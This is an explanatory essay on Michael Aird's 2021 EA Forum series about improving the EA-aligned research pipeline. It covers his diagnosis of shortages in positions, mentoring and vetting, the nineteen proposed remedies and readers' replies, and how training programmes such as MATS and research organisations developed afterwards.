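# Michael Aird's "Improving the EA-Aligned Research Pipeline": Its Diagnosis, Its Proposals and What Was Tried Afterwards

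## What Aird thought was going wrong in 2021

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with their time and money. Much of its work is research into which problems deserve attention and what would help with them. In 2021 Michael Aird, then a researcher at the organisation Rethink Priorities, published a series of five posts called *Improving the EA-Aligned Research Pipeline* on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site. He used "EA-aligned research" to mean research on questions that effective altruists consider high priority, whether it is done at an EA organisation, a university or an ordinary think tank. The pipeline is the set of processes by which people become productive researchers and questions become finished research.

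Rethink Priorities does research meant to inform policymakers and large foundations about how to help people and animals, now and in the long-term future. It also runs the annual survey of effective altruists. Aird had a background in political and cognitive psychology and in teaching, according to Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea*, and had done research for two smaller organisations before joining Rethink Priorities. Longview's staff page *Michael Aird* now lists him as the head of its AI grantmaking.

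Aird's series is an insider's informed opinion, and he acknowledged its limits. In the introduction, *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021), which he signed MichaelA, he reported having done about six full-time months of academic research, which had produced one paper, and about eleven months of research at EA organisations. He had spent roughly 50 hours writing, editing and discussing the series, though he had thought about its subject a good deal since early 2020. He had not read into metascience, the study of how research works. He also had not interviewed or surveyed anyone, which he called a weakness. He warned that his framing leaned towards non-academic work for EA readers and towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

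The introduction appeared on 11 May 2021, the diagnosis on 14 May and a post on goals on 21 May. *Intervention options for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021), a list of nineteen possible remedies, followed on 28 May. The last post, *Improving EAs' use of non-EA options for research training, credentials, testing fit, etc.* (2021), appeared on 11 September. Aird had first announced five posts and eighteen remedies. By the fourth post he was promising a sixth, on a database of research projects, but he never published that post.

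### People, questions and money

In the introduction, Aird observed that many people had the skills and the wish to do EA-aligned research, or could acquire the skills with some mentoring. Others had already written down many open questions, and many funders would pay for good answers. He granted that these people, questions and funders regularly came together to produce new research and new researchers, and he thought the movement probably managed this better than most comparable communities. But the process was slow and left many of them unmatched at any given time. It also took up experienced people's time in one-to-one career advice, long hiring rounds and grant evaluations. And it went wrong more often than it should, when newcomers picked unimportant questions or handled important ones badly, or when employers and funders passed over excellent people.

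Aird's example was his own employer, Rethink Priorities, which had just received about 665 applications for about ten places in a summer research internship, an acceptance rate of 1.5%. At the second stage of selection, it rejected many applicants who seemed potentially quite promising. At the third, Aird wrote, it rejected some whom it was fairly confident it would have been happy to hire with somewhat more funding and management capacity. These rejections are stronger evidence of a problem than the low acceptance rate, since many of the 665 may have been poor fits or may have applied to several such programmes at once. The organisation later reported in *2021 fellowship and internship program at Rethink Priorities* that it eventually invited eleven people, nine visiting fellows and two interns, who worked there between June and September.

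The mention of funding is in slight tension with the claim that funders were happy to pay. Aird still thought money mattered, and said so in a footnote to the second post. He also thought that funders sometimes find it hard to judge organisations, just as organisations find it hard to judge applicants, which would partly explain how an organisation could be short of money when the movement was not.

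### Ten observations, four shortages

The second post, *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (2021), lists ten observations without grouping them. Three restate the puzzle that there are many open questions, many organisations and funders that want research and researchers, and many people with little experience who want to do research. Aird called this last group "aspiring/junior researchers" and stressed that they wanted different things. Some hoped for a research career, some wanted to try research to see whether it suited them, and others wanted to learn something useful for another career or had a thesis to write anyway. The other seven observations describe what stood in their way, and they are easier to follow when sorted by what was in short supply: positions, mentoring and management, vetting, and support for people working alone.

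The scarcity of research positions produced two opposite mistakes. Aird thought many of the people trying to become EA researchers would do better in other work, given their comparative strengths and the few jobs available. They had trouble finding this out, so they kept training and applying, which took up their own time and that of the people reading their applications. Many others probably did have a comparative advantage in research but never applied, or applied and could not get in. Both mistakes stem from poor information, since an applicant learns very little from being rejected by a programme that accepts one person in sixty-six. Aird therefore wanted some people to give up sooner and others to try harder, and he included less time wasted by the first group among the goals of a better pipeline.

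Aird cited *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) to show how bad the job search could get. It is a pseudonymous account by someone who had ranked 16th among some 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. This person applied for 20 positions in longtermism, movement-building and grantmaking, withdrew from three, and received no offer. The hours listed add up to about 300, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and only four of the 20 application processes paid anything. The applicant regretted the rejections less than not having known the odds, because knowing them would have prompted an earlier look at other careers. This is only one case. The Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute rejected this applicant after 50 hours of application work, but accepted a commenter on the post who had spent 30 hours applying.

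To explain why organisations could not simply create more positions, Aird drew on Benjamin Todd, then chief executive of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), by Koehler, Todd and colleagues, Todd described a movement that had first lacked money, then talented people, and by 2020 lacked specialist skills and the organisational capacity to find, train and manage newcomers. He thought a recent graduate with no particular expertise might have found it easier to get a job in 2016. He gave the example of a hiring round at Open Philanthropy, a multi-billion-dollar foundation. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés; as Todd remembered it, the foundation gave trials to twelve and hired five. It plainly had the money to hire more. Todd said he did not know why it hadn't, but he pointed to how much it takes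 to train someone.

Aird made two observations about this shortage. The first was that the existing remedies, such as one-to-one conversations and a handful of research training programmes (fixed-term internships or fellowships in which participants do research under a mentor), demanded too much time from senior people, who had little of it. The second was that senior people still had capacity to help "if efficiently leveraged". He had small contributions in mind, such as having one or two half-hour calls with a newcomer, adding topic ideas to a shared list, or noting which questions seemed most important. His evidence was a number of conversations and the readiness of many senior people to mentor in existing programmes. The two observations are compatible only because a half-hour call differs from managing an employee. These small contributions would not have helped Rethink Priorities take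 on the candidates it rejected at the third stage.

Vetting means judging whether a person or project is good enough to hire or fund. Aird took the idea that it was in short supply from *EA is vetting-constrained*, an anonymous 2019 Forum post. Its author guessed that ten to twenty new organisations could use the movement's idle money and people, and suspected that grantmakers did not fund them partly because they deliberately kept a high standard and partly because they had too few staff to find out who met it. The evidence was anecdotal. One start-up had approached at least four grantmakers, of which three deferred to the fourth, and the fourth postponed its decision several times and conceded that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. Aird applied the argument to individuals too. He thought employers and funders would take on more people if they could trust them to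 do good work without much training or checking.

That leaves people working on their own. Aird thought more of them should try, even if they spent only ten hours on a blog post, because an attempt can show whether research suits them and gives others something to judge. Many never started. Some could not afford to cut their paid hours. Others could not find a worthwhile question, choose between several, or break one into manageable parts. Some feared doing badly without a mentor or felt they needed permission. Those who did start often chose a less important question than they might have, lost motivation, or had no clear idea who the work was for, so nobody criticised it, built on it or acted on it. Even when someone did impressive work alone, organisations sometimes lacked the money or managers to hire them.

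Aird's eighth observation is that a huge number of researchers outside the movement could be working on more important questions. Drawing them in is a form of field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or coordination of people in a field. David Reinstein, who had commented on drafts of the series, told Aird in January 2022 that he had underrated this group, since many academics already want their research to improve the world.

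Two gaps in the diagnosis came up in the comments, and Aird acknowledged both. He said little about how research reaches the people who could use it. He was also undecided about how much it matters to produce more fairly good researchers compared with a few exceptional ones. The second gap is serious for funders because, if a few people do most of the valuable work, as Todd was inclined to think, finding them matters more than helping hundreds of others improve.

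### Was vetting the constraint?

About two hours after the second post went up, a reader called AllAmericanBreakfast disputed its claim about vetting, citing comments on the 2019 post by three people with grantmaking experience. Denise Melchin, who managed a fund for "meta" projects, which support the movement itself, had written that her area lacked mentoring and outreach rather than vetting. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had written that the bottleneck "isn't in vetting precisely". Jan Kulveit of the Future of Humanity Institute had written that few people had the final say on difficult proposals and that those people were busy. The reader concluded that the movement had solved its money problem and now lacked good projects and people able to run them. The reader added that some resource will always be the scarcest, so a surplus of money does not show that grantmakers are making a mistake.

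Aird accepted this reading of Melchin only for meta projects. He pointed out that Zabel had gone on to say that each grant now took more effort, whether to find the project, vet it, advise the team or change its direction, and had called for more experienced grantmakers and mentors. He found Kulveit's comment mixed. A few days later he made a better argument, that grantmakers often don't really assess a project because they never hear of it or because a quick glance suggests it would be hard to assess. He also quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy on AI governance, where funders were often unsure whether reaching a given policy goal would do good or harm. In such cases, more research would make vetting easier.

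AllAmericanBreakfast used "constraint" to mean the one resource in shortest supply, and assumed that grantmakers were already judging projects as well as they could. AllAmericanBreakfast explained this on 20 May, and worried that the two of them were talking past each other. Aird meant any resource that would do appreciable good if there were more of it, and he had agreed from the start that vetting was not the only one. Todd proposed asking how much extra progress one more unit of each resource would bring, which makes constraint a matter of degree. On that definition, vetting can be an important constraint without being the main one, which resolves much of the disagreement.

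The remaining factual question is what another hour of vetting would have achieved. Only Melchin had offered figures, and for her fund the answer is close to nothing. The fund had time to spare for vetting. It financed perhaps a quarter of its applicants and was reasonably confident that about half fell short. When she looked harder at the borderline quarter, she only confirmed her first impression. Kulveit, who was talking about ambitious long-term projects, thought that the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement, and that extra staff at the funders would help less than one might expect. Zabel's wish for people who could both judge and mentor suggests the same shortage. If they were right, vetting and mentoring drew on the same few people's time, and it matters little which of the two is called the bottleneck.

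None of the three, however, was writing about junior researchers looking for a first job. The internship is more relevant, and it is evidence against vetting being the tightest limit. Rethink Priorities had already assessed the applicants it turned away at the third stage and thought well of them, but it lacked the money and managers to employ them. In a June reply to another reader, Aird called mentorship and management "a really important bottleneck" in EA research and said he expected them to remain one.

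### What a remedy should achieve

Before listing remedies, Aird set out the goals they might serve. His third post, *Goals we might have when taking actions to improve the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021), adapted from notes for one training programme, sorts these goals into three groups. The first covers the future usefulness of the junior researchers, including their skills, their contacts, a test of their fit, help with career plans, and credible signals of ability that an employer can check easily. If a programme gives people a fair chance to produce something, failing to do so is also a signal. The second group concerns the pipeline. A programme can teach its organisers what works, give new mentors and managers practice, and win the funding and mentor time it needs to continue. The third group is miscellaneous and includes the direct value of the research produced, greater interest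 in EA ideas, more diversity, enjoyment, and the avoidance of harm, for instance to a participant's later career.

These goals can conflict. For example, an adviser might have to choose between steering students towards especially important thesis topics and helping them find excellent supervisors and general research training on less relevant topics. An important thesis may be useful in itself and may draw the student and others towards EA concerns, but an excellent supervisor is more likely to produce a skilled researcher. Aird thought the first option was usually better if one cared most about immediate results and awareness, and the second if one cared most about skills. He did not say how much weight each goal should get. He advised programme designers to work out which goals applied to their case and to consider interviewing or surveying the people who would use the programme.

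## The nineteen proposed remedies and the replies they drew

Aird, again writing as MichaelA, listed his nineteen remedies in very rough order of promise, based on how important, tractable and neglected each seemed. He considered only their effects on the research pipeline and had no systematic data. He also found it hard to say what the ranking meant, because each remedy could take many forms of differing value. He first mentioned the order only in a footnote, but moved it into the main text after a reader, Ben Snodin, found the nineteen options a bit overwhelming with so little structure.

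The most detailed reply came from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who was helping to run a new organisation, Redwood Research. He also judged grant applications as a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement's other work (Vollmer and Deere, *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*). When the managers took questions on the Forum in June 2021, Aird asked what they thought of his list, and Shlegeris went through it item by item. Aird then copied the answer under his own post.

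| Rank | Aird's remedy | Shlegeris's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create, enlarge or improve research organisations | In favour |
| 2 | Create, enlarge or improve research training programmes | In favour, but willing mentors are scarce |
| 3 | Increase grantmaking capacity and improve grantmaking | Good, but not much of a bottleneck for research |
| 4 | Expand or imitate Effective Thesis, which coaches students on thesis topics | Unexcited for longtermist research, but unsure |
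| 5 | Make better use of training and credentials from outside EA | No view, as Aird had not yet published the post on it |
| 6 | Get outsiders to do more research on priority topics | Hard to achieve without clearer problems to hand over |
| 7 | Build a central database of research projects | Pessimistic |
| 8 | Use Elicit, an automated research assistant, or a similar tool | Pessimistic, but unsure |
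| 9 | Forecast the impact of projects | Worth doing to some extent |
| 10 | Offer more mentoring, feedback and collaboration | Somewhat good among juniors, better with seniors |
| 11 | Vet researchers better and share the results | In favour |
| 12 | Offer more career advice and help with networking | Good, but needs very sociable, well-connected people |
| 13 | Lower the cost of testing fit and building skills | Doubtful, as it may attract less promising people |
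| 14 | Produce better educational materials | Unsure; would mostly use materials from outside EA |
| 15 | Develop market-like mechanisms for altruism | Likes the idea, but not for this purpose |
| 16 | Make better use of online forums | In favour |
| 17 | Increase the number of aspiring and junior researchers | Exceptional ones are scarce |
| 18 | Increase the money available for research | "almost entirely useless" |
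| 19 | Publish positive case studies | A good use of someone's time |

### Why organisations came first

Aird thought research organisations should employ a substantial share of EA-aligned researchers, though not necessarily most of them, and do a substantial share of the vetting and training. This would require more organisations, or larger and better ones. He wanted their leaders to plan for fairly quick but orderly growth by building strong operations teams, hiring people who could later manage others, and letting staff practise management. Individuals could learn to manage, mentor or run operations, and might consider founding organisations. Funders could support organisations that seemed able to grow well, pay for new ones, and practise "active funding", in which a grantmaker helps start a project instead of waiting for an application. Aird had followed some of this advice himself, choosing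 Rethink Priorities over other offers partly because it had grown well and he might later manage people there.

The second proposal was training programmes, in which Aird included some volunteering schemes. One of his examples was the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), whose staff were encouraging others to set up similar programmes. He had also created an online workspace where organisers could share materials and ask each other questions.

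In a footnote, Aird suggested that organisations and training programmes might make each other more valuable, because more organisations would mean more permanent jobs for a programme's graduates, and more programmes would give organisations more skilled, motivated and vetted candidates. This is plausible in the long run, and it implies that funders who expand only the programmes will mostly increase the number of people competing for the same jobs. In the short run, organisations and programmes may compete for the same people, because those who can supervise interns are often those who would manage new staff.

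The third item was grantmaking capacity, by which Aird meant people's ability to judge or create funding opportunities, not the money itself. Funders could increase it by hiring or training grantmakers, getting part-time grantmakers to work more hours, or giving other individuals money to grant onwards. He ranked it high because it could bring money faster to junior researchers and to every other remedy on the list. In a comment he quoted Jonas Vollmer, who ran the group of funds that included the Infrastructure Fund. Vollmer thought grantmaking capacity was the main limit on a sister fund for longtermist projects, though he expected this could change within months.

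### Why more people and more money came near the bottom

Following Todd, Aird thought the number of people entering the pipeline mattered less than the capacity to train them, vet them and put them to good use. More entrants would still produce some more researchers and give employers better candidates to choose from. But the extra entrants would give up other work to try. Repeated rejection might put some of them off effective altruism, coordination and trust might become harder, and careless work might damage the field's reputation.

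Aird ranked money low, but the eighteenth item covers only extra money for research itself. He thought that money spent on improving the pipeline might do more good, and all three of his top items would need some. He also distinguished the amount of money available from the amount of good research that funders pay for, which depends on grantmakers and the supply of projects too.

Aird proposed replacing some of this guesswork with evidence. Someone could look at what people had done since joining an EA research organisation, going through a training programme, or doing a PhD under an outside supervisor. The investigator would then compare this with what similar people had done without those experiences, or with reasonable guesses about what the first group would otherwise have done. Aird knew of at least one attempt at roughly this, but warned that it would be hard to be confident about cause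 and effect.

### Mentors or grantmakers?

Shlegeris shared Aird's enthusiasm for organisations and training programmes, but disagreed about the third item. He thought evaluating a research grant took far less time than mentoring the recipient. He said that if an applicant already had a mentor who would be somewhat accountable for the result, he could make the grant in about two hours, spending half an hour with the applicant, half an hour with the mentor and an hour on overhead. Forty such grants take 80 hours, so if each lasts four months, one grantmaker can keep forty researchers funded by working a little under five hours a week.

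Shlegeris thought established researchers should be more willing to mentor people for an hour or two a week. At that rate, mentoring forty researchers would take 40 to 80 hours a week, roughly nine to seventeen times the grantmaker's load.

His calculation leaves out the applications that a grantmaker rejects. Jonas_, Daniel and colleagues (2021), in *EA Infrastructure Fund*, reported 26 grants from 58 applications in the fund's previous round, excluding applications it had rejected immediately. If every rejected application also took two hours, the weekly load would roughly double to ten hours, still far less than the mentors' load. A more serious limitation is that vetting takes the grantmaker little time in this example partly because a willing mentor has already done much of it. The estimate doesn't apply to applicants who know no potential mentor. This may be why Shlegeris doubted the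 need for more grantmakers but supported Aird's eleventh item, better vetting of researchers. He wondered whether to design a standard interview himself.

Shlegeris also thought mentors should supervise projects they found interesting and aim for results they would use, since otherwise they would be tempted not to try very hard. Mentoring this way would take senior people much more effort than the half-hour calls Aird had hoped for in his diagnosis. Shlegeris doubted that easy measures such as a website could replace that effort, and thought most of the useful work looked like "a long schlep".

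Aird's main example under the thirteenth item was cheap accommodation, such as a hotel in England, formerly called the EA Hotel, that gives people free or cheap board while they study or try out research. Shlegeris worried that the most promising people would have other sources of money and could live near the movement's main centres, so the hotel would tend to attract less promising people. He preferred to fund people to try research very hard for a while and then, if it went badly, make "a clean break". That would serve one of Aird's aims, helping people unsuited to research find out sooner.

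### Are promising juniors scarce?

Shlegeris wrote that Todd was wrong about the number of junior researchers. He thought extremely promising juniors were a bottleneck and that the movement had enough capacity to mentor them. He had met two undergraduates at the movement's conferences whom he immediately wanted to hire, and both now had jobs he considered very impactful. He would happily have spent ten hours a week managing three more people like them, but he knew few.

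For a larger group, people in roughly the top quarter of Stanford undergraduates by research ability, he agreed that mentoring was the bigger constraint. He advised people between about the 25th and 90th percentiles of intellectual promise at top universities to first learn a specific skill, such as programming, machine learning or reviewing the biological literature. They could do this without much help from senior researchers, and would then have something to offer those researchers.

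Todd's position was closer to this than Shlegeris suggested. In his interview with Koehler and colleagues, Todd also said that the movement was short of unusually able people, though not of young generalists.

The remaining disagreement is about recruitment. If exceptional people are rare, a general increase in applicants will bring in a few of them, but also many more people for the same few senior people to assess, mentor or turn away. Shlegeris's argument supports a targeted search for talent better than it supports Aird's seventeenth item as written. But his evidence is weak. The two undergraduates who impressed him at conferences show that such people exist, but not how many others the movement misses because they never attend one.

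### How much would more money help?

Aird was surprised that Shlegeris thought extra research funding was almost useless, and asked him to explain. Shlegeris answered that factors other than money limited all the remedies on the list. He guessed that even a new donor with $100 billion would raise the total value of longtermist work by only perhaps 20%. He made an exception for causes outside longtermism, such as global health charities, which could absorb much more money.

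Vollmer, who was also the Infrastructure Fund's acting chairperson, then offered a toy model:

value = funding^0.2 × talent^0.6

Under this formula, doubling funding increases value by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2), doubling talent by about 52%, and doubling both by about 74%. Funding would have to grow eightfold to add as much value as doubling talent.

Vollmer based the exponents on a judgement that returns diminish slowly, not on data. He also assumed that longtermism would eventually have between $30 billion and $300 billion, and took $100 billion as his central case, so the imaginary donor's gift exactly doubles the total. The same gift would raise value by about 34% if the starting total were $30 billion, but by only about 6% if it were $300 billion.

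The model also treats talent as a single quantity, which Todd had warned against because different problems need different skills. It assumes that money does not change the amount of talent, so it leaves out much of what Aird wanted funders to do, which was to increase the supply of talent by paying for training, managers and new organisations. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to express the view that people were scarcer than money in 2021, but it can't show whether a particular training programme deserves a grant.

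### Established researchers and lighter supervision

If mentors are the scarcest resource, an obvious remedy is to recruit people who can already mentor. Linch Zhang, a colleague of Aird's at Rethink Priorities, pointed out that Aird's list neglected this. Zhang observed that established researchers can become interested in effective altruism and join at a senior level, rather than starting as junior EA researchers and working upwards. Zhang had no very obvious examples, but suggested several possible case studies, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the economist Michael Kremer and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The comment scored higher than any other under the post. Aird agreed that he had not given the route enough emphasis, although his sixth item, on research by outsiders, touched on it.

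Aird suggested Allan Dafoe as another example. Dafoe was a political scientist who had changed topics when already fairly senior, and his seniority had helped him play a key role in GovAI, an AI governance research group. A commenter, HowieL, disagreed and quoted an interview in which Dafoe said he had been interested in AI since his student days and had long meant to work on it once he had tenure. In 2016 the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, convinced him he could not wait, and he contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute.

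Zhang then asked whether Dafoe would have ended up in the field even if there had been 75% less public writing of Bostrom's calibre. If so, his case offers little support for outreach to senior academics. Aird replied that outreach could still be useful if it brought such a move forward by, say, five years, and Zhang agreed. By Dafoe's account, though, it was AlphaGo that led him to move sooner. The movement's clearest contribution was to have an institute ready to work with him when he wrote, which supports Aird's first item more than it supports outreach.

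Snodin wanted to make it easier for junior researchers to meet more experienced ones. Snodin thought the junior researcher would often benefit greatly and the senior one at least a little, but that someone had to arrange the contact or encourage people to seek it. Snodin admitted that this view rested mostly on limited personal experience. Aird's post describes one way to give senior researchers a reason to take part, which is to let them delegate research tasks they want done anyway. He asked two people who had worked as research assistants to senior EA researchers, and both said it had been very good for their learning. The arrangement also fits Shlegeris's advice that mentors should supervise work they care about.

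Jamie Harris, who worked at the Sentience Institute, proposed paying people to write literature reviews with little supervision. Harris, a history graduate, had reviewed research in psychology, ethics and management, and thought this taught some of the research methods and useful knowledge that a PhD does. It would not provide a PhD's prestige or close supervision, though submitting the reviews to journals might partly make up for this. Colleagues' comments had been useful mainly at the start and end of each project, so a supervisor could be absent for most of it. The most rigorous reviews need a second person to check the data, which would take more coordination. Aird liked the idea and noted that the movement's main website already suggested writing such reviews. Harris replied that even a little infrastructure, such as funding and a way to find reviewers, might get more people to do it.

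### What people in AI safety wanted

Shlegeris's reply appears to be the only detailed public response to the list from an AI safety researcher. The series drew modest attention on the Forum, where readers vote on posts. Aird's introduction scored 63, the diagnosis 70, the list of remedies 49, and the other two posts 22 and 23, while a post on humanities research ideas that linked to the series scored 151. None of the Forum posts recorded as linking to the introduction is specifically about building the field of AI safety. Scores measure attention more than influence, and organisers may have used the posts without mentioning them in public.

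Chris Leong's *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, from roughly the same period, is a better guide to what people in AI safety wanted, though Leong did not ask about Aird's list. He spoke to researchers, organisers and people trying to enter the field, and warned that they were not a random sample. Many wanted the field to grow, but he gave little weight to how many did, because people trying to enter a field will naturally favour its growth.

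Several interviewees described a shortage of mentors and places to work. Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been able to mentor more people than he could have managed alone because SERI handled the interviews and logistics. The fourteen participants had all taken an introductory course on AI safety. They spent some months on shared readings, then summarised and extended a piece of research, and finally attempted an open problem. Hubinger gave each of them half an hour a week at first, then halved the group and gave those who remained an hour each, so his calls took seven hours a week in both stages. He hoped other researchers would copy the model. He also wanted a new organisation where people could work, because he thought none of the existing ones could grow quickly.

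AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on research projects, had trouble getting mentors to return. Remmelt, one of its organisers, explained that participants had proposed the projects and mentors often weren't very interested in them. For the next camp, the mentors would propose the problems. The camp's experience supports Shlegeris's point about mentors' motivation.

JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, which advised newcomers, wanted someone to ask the major organisations why they were not twice as big. He suspected that the reason was not a lack of money. He thought reviewers worried more about accepting a weak candidate than about missing a good one, and that some capable people had nothing on their applications that a reviewer could easily assess. He also knew people who would not apply again to a fund that had rejected them without feedback.

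The interviewees disagreed most about money. Adam Shimi, who coordinated the camp's mentors, said there was plenty of it for AI safety research but too few places to do the work, and that a new organisation would need experienced people. Richard, a formerly funded researcher who had left the field, called money the biggest barrier. Another interviewee found grants risky and small compared with Silicon Valley salaries. Shimi thought initial funding was easy to get, but saw no plan for long-term support outside the large laboratories. A field can therefore have more money than its funders know how to spend while individual researchers still can't count on an income. Shlegeris's dismissal of extra funding addresses the surplus but not the insecure incomes.

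## Mentored programmes and research organisations since 2021

Aird worked on both of his top remedies himself. In a comment under his list, he said that he was mainly testing and improving his fit for managing research, and that he had spent a lot of time on Rethink Priorities' first research internships. He also set up the online workspace for programme organisers, advised some of them on their plans and mentored participants. He had made most of these choices before drafting the sequence, so they show how seriously he took the ideas rather than what effect the posts had.

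By June 2023 Aird was co-leading Rethink Priorities' AI governance team. In *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* (2023), he described a staff of eleven, working in small groups on the control of AI chips, China, AI companies' safety practices and US regulation. He wrote that decision-makers wanted more work than the team could supply, and that the team had enough managers and operations staff to hire more people if it got more funding. In 2021 Rethink Priorities had rejected interns it wanted because it lacked both money and managers, but by 2023 this team, at least, lacked only money.

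Rethink Priorities then launched the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that Aird co-founded and that took over much of this work. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists strengthening the field's talent pipelines as one of IAPS's two main activities. According to IAPS's staff page, Aird co-directed it until November 2023. He then worked at RAND, a large American research organisation. Longview credits him with helping RAND's centre on AI and security grow to more than 100 people, and GovAI lists him as RAND's head of talent. He now runs Longview's AI grantmaking and sits on the board of MATS, the best documented of the AI safety training programmes.

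Aird therefore spent several years on the remedy he had ranked first. But nothing shows that these organisations grew because of the sequence. His 2023 update points to a more obvious cause, the large increase in government and public interest in AI since the previous autumn.

### From a student project to MATS

Aird's examples of training programmes in 2021 included SERI (the Stanford group) and the summer fellowship of the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. MATS grew out of SERI and, according to a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, began as a part-time project run by students. Its pilot seems to have been the small scheme in which SERI handled interviews and logistics for Evan Hubinger. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the first full-scale cohort, in which 31 fellows worked with 7 mentors, online for five weeks and then in Berkeley for eight. The summer 2026 cohort had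 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

No known source connects MATS or any similar programme to Aird's sequence. SERI was already running when Aird wrote it. Two years later, Ryan Kidd of MATS gave his own reasons for such programmes in a memo with many links, none of them to Aird's posts.

Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argued that the field should pursue many approaches to AI safety at once, because nobody knew which would work or how much time was left. He thought the main obstacle was a shortage of "research leads", people who can decide which danger to work on and keep a project useful as AI changes. Engineers and research assistants were easier to train, because a programming bootcamp needs only machine-learning tutors, who are plentiful. Leads needed mentors to correct them quickly and pass on unwritten knowledge, and peers to criticise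 their ideas.

Kidd's evidence was mostly anecdotal. Redwood Research, which Shlegeris had hoped in 2021 to make scalable, had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire enough research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had hired almost nobody for a long time, then took on five people as soon as one suitable researcher joined. Both stories support Aird's emphasis on management, but Kidd concluded from them that there should be more safety organisations and that each should stay small, because growing beyond its capacity to manage research would dilute its vision. On this view, training programmes matter partly because they produce founders. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* reports that a tenth of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

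Many similar programmes now run alongside MATS. GovAI runs fellowships in AI governance, ERA and LASR Labs run research fellowships in Britain, and SPAR offers part-time mentored projects. Astra, a five-month fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, also provides research managers. Anthropic pays its own fellows to work with its researchers for four months. The programmes overlap, and people often move from one to another.

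### How MATS uses senior researchers' time

MATS chooses its mentors before they choose fellows. In *MATS mentor selection*, Filan and Kidd described the process for winter 2024–25. Eighty-seven researchers applied to be mentors and asked for about 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants, with a median of four advisers per applicant. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and took some with scores between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It then decided how many fellows each mentor would get, using the advisers' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from research managers and former fellows.

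Filan and Kidd called this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisers, advisers help pick mentors, and mentors pick fellows. This lets an organisation back research its own staff can't fully judge. One reader objected that outsiders had no reason to trust the chain unless MATS named the advisers, since statistics about their backgrounds were weak evidence of their judgement.

The figures also give some reason to doubt Shlegeris's view that willing mentors were scarce. Mentors asked for nearly three times as many fellows as MATS could take, so a shortage of willing mentors did not limit this cohort. Good mentors may still have been scarce, since some of those 87 applicants received low ratings.

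Until 2026, mentors or groups of mentors, which MATS calls streams, reviewed their own applicants. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS introduced a central review in which language models did much of the early screening. The figures come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
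| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In the largest track, which covers experimental research, the second stage used a weighted score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical component is machine-learning engineering, 30% is software engineering and 20% is mathematics. In the research component, experience in a field close to the mentors' work counts for 85% of its value, and experience in a distant field counts for 60%. A perfect research record in a distant field therefore adds 30 points instead of 50 to a score out of 100. Across all tracks, the central stages removed 1,399 applicants before any mentor had to read their applications.

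Applicants do some of the work instead. In the latest round, for fellowships starting in January 2027, MATS told them to expect to spend a few hours on the first form, which includes a 20-minute reasoning test. The coding test takes those who reach it another three to five hours, and mentors may then add their own interviews and tests. A matching process determines the offers, using rankings from both applicants and mentors.

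Once the programme starts, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, research managers also see most fellows and mentors weekly. The managers track progress, help with research strategy and grant applications, and deal with whatever is holding a project up. Mentors can therefore concentrate on questions that need expert knowledge, while the research manager notices when a fellow is stuck.

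If each fellow gets an hour of mentoring a week, 120 fellows need a little over an hour a week from each of 100 mentors. In 2022 there were more than four fellows per mentor. Between the two summers, the number of mentors rose fourteenfold, while the number of fellows rose only fourfold. MATS has grown mainly by asking for so little of each mentor's time that many more senior people agree to mentor, rather than by giving each mentor more fellows. Individual mentors' loads vary, because mentors can share fellows and some take several.

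In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 72% of the former fellows who answered a 2024 survey said mentoring was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their fellow participants. The mentors who helped less generally had very little time, so there is a limit to how little time a mentor can usefully give. Help from fellow participants takes none of senior researchers' time. Aird had ranked contact among junior researchers tenth, and Shlegeris had thought it only somewhat useful, so both may have underrated it.

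All this screening predicts performance poorly. When MATS (2026) analysed its selection data, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. This is partly because only accepted applicants could be rated, and a test looks less predictive when the comparison includes only people who did well on it. Even so, MATS probably turns away many people who would have done about as well as those it accepts.

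### Did the number of jobs keep up?

Applications to MATS nearly doubled between the summers of 2024 and 2026, from 1,184 to 2,210 by the slightly different count in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Places grew too, but many research fellowships still accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of publications on hiring. The review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a research fellowship in 2026.

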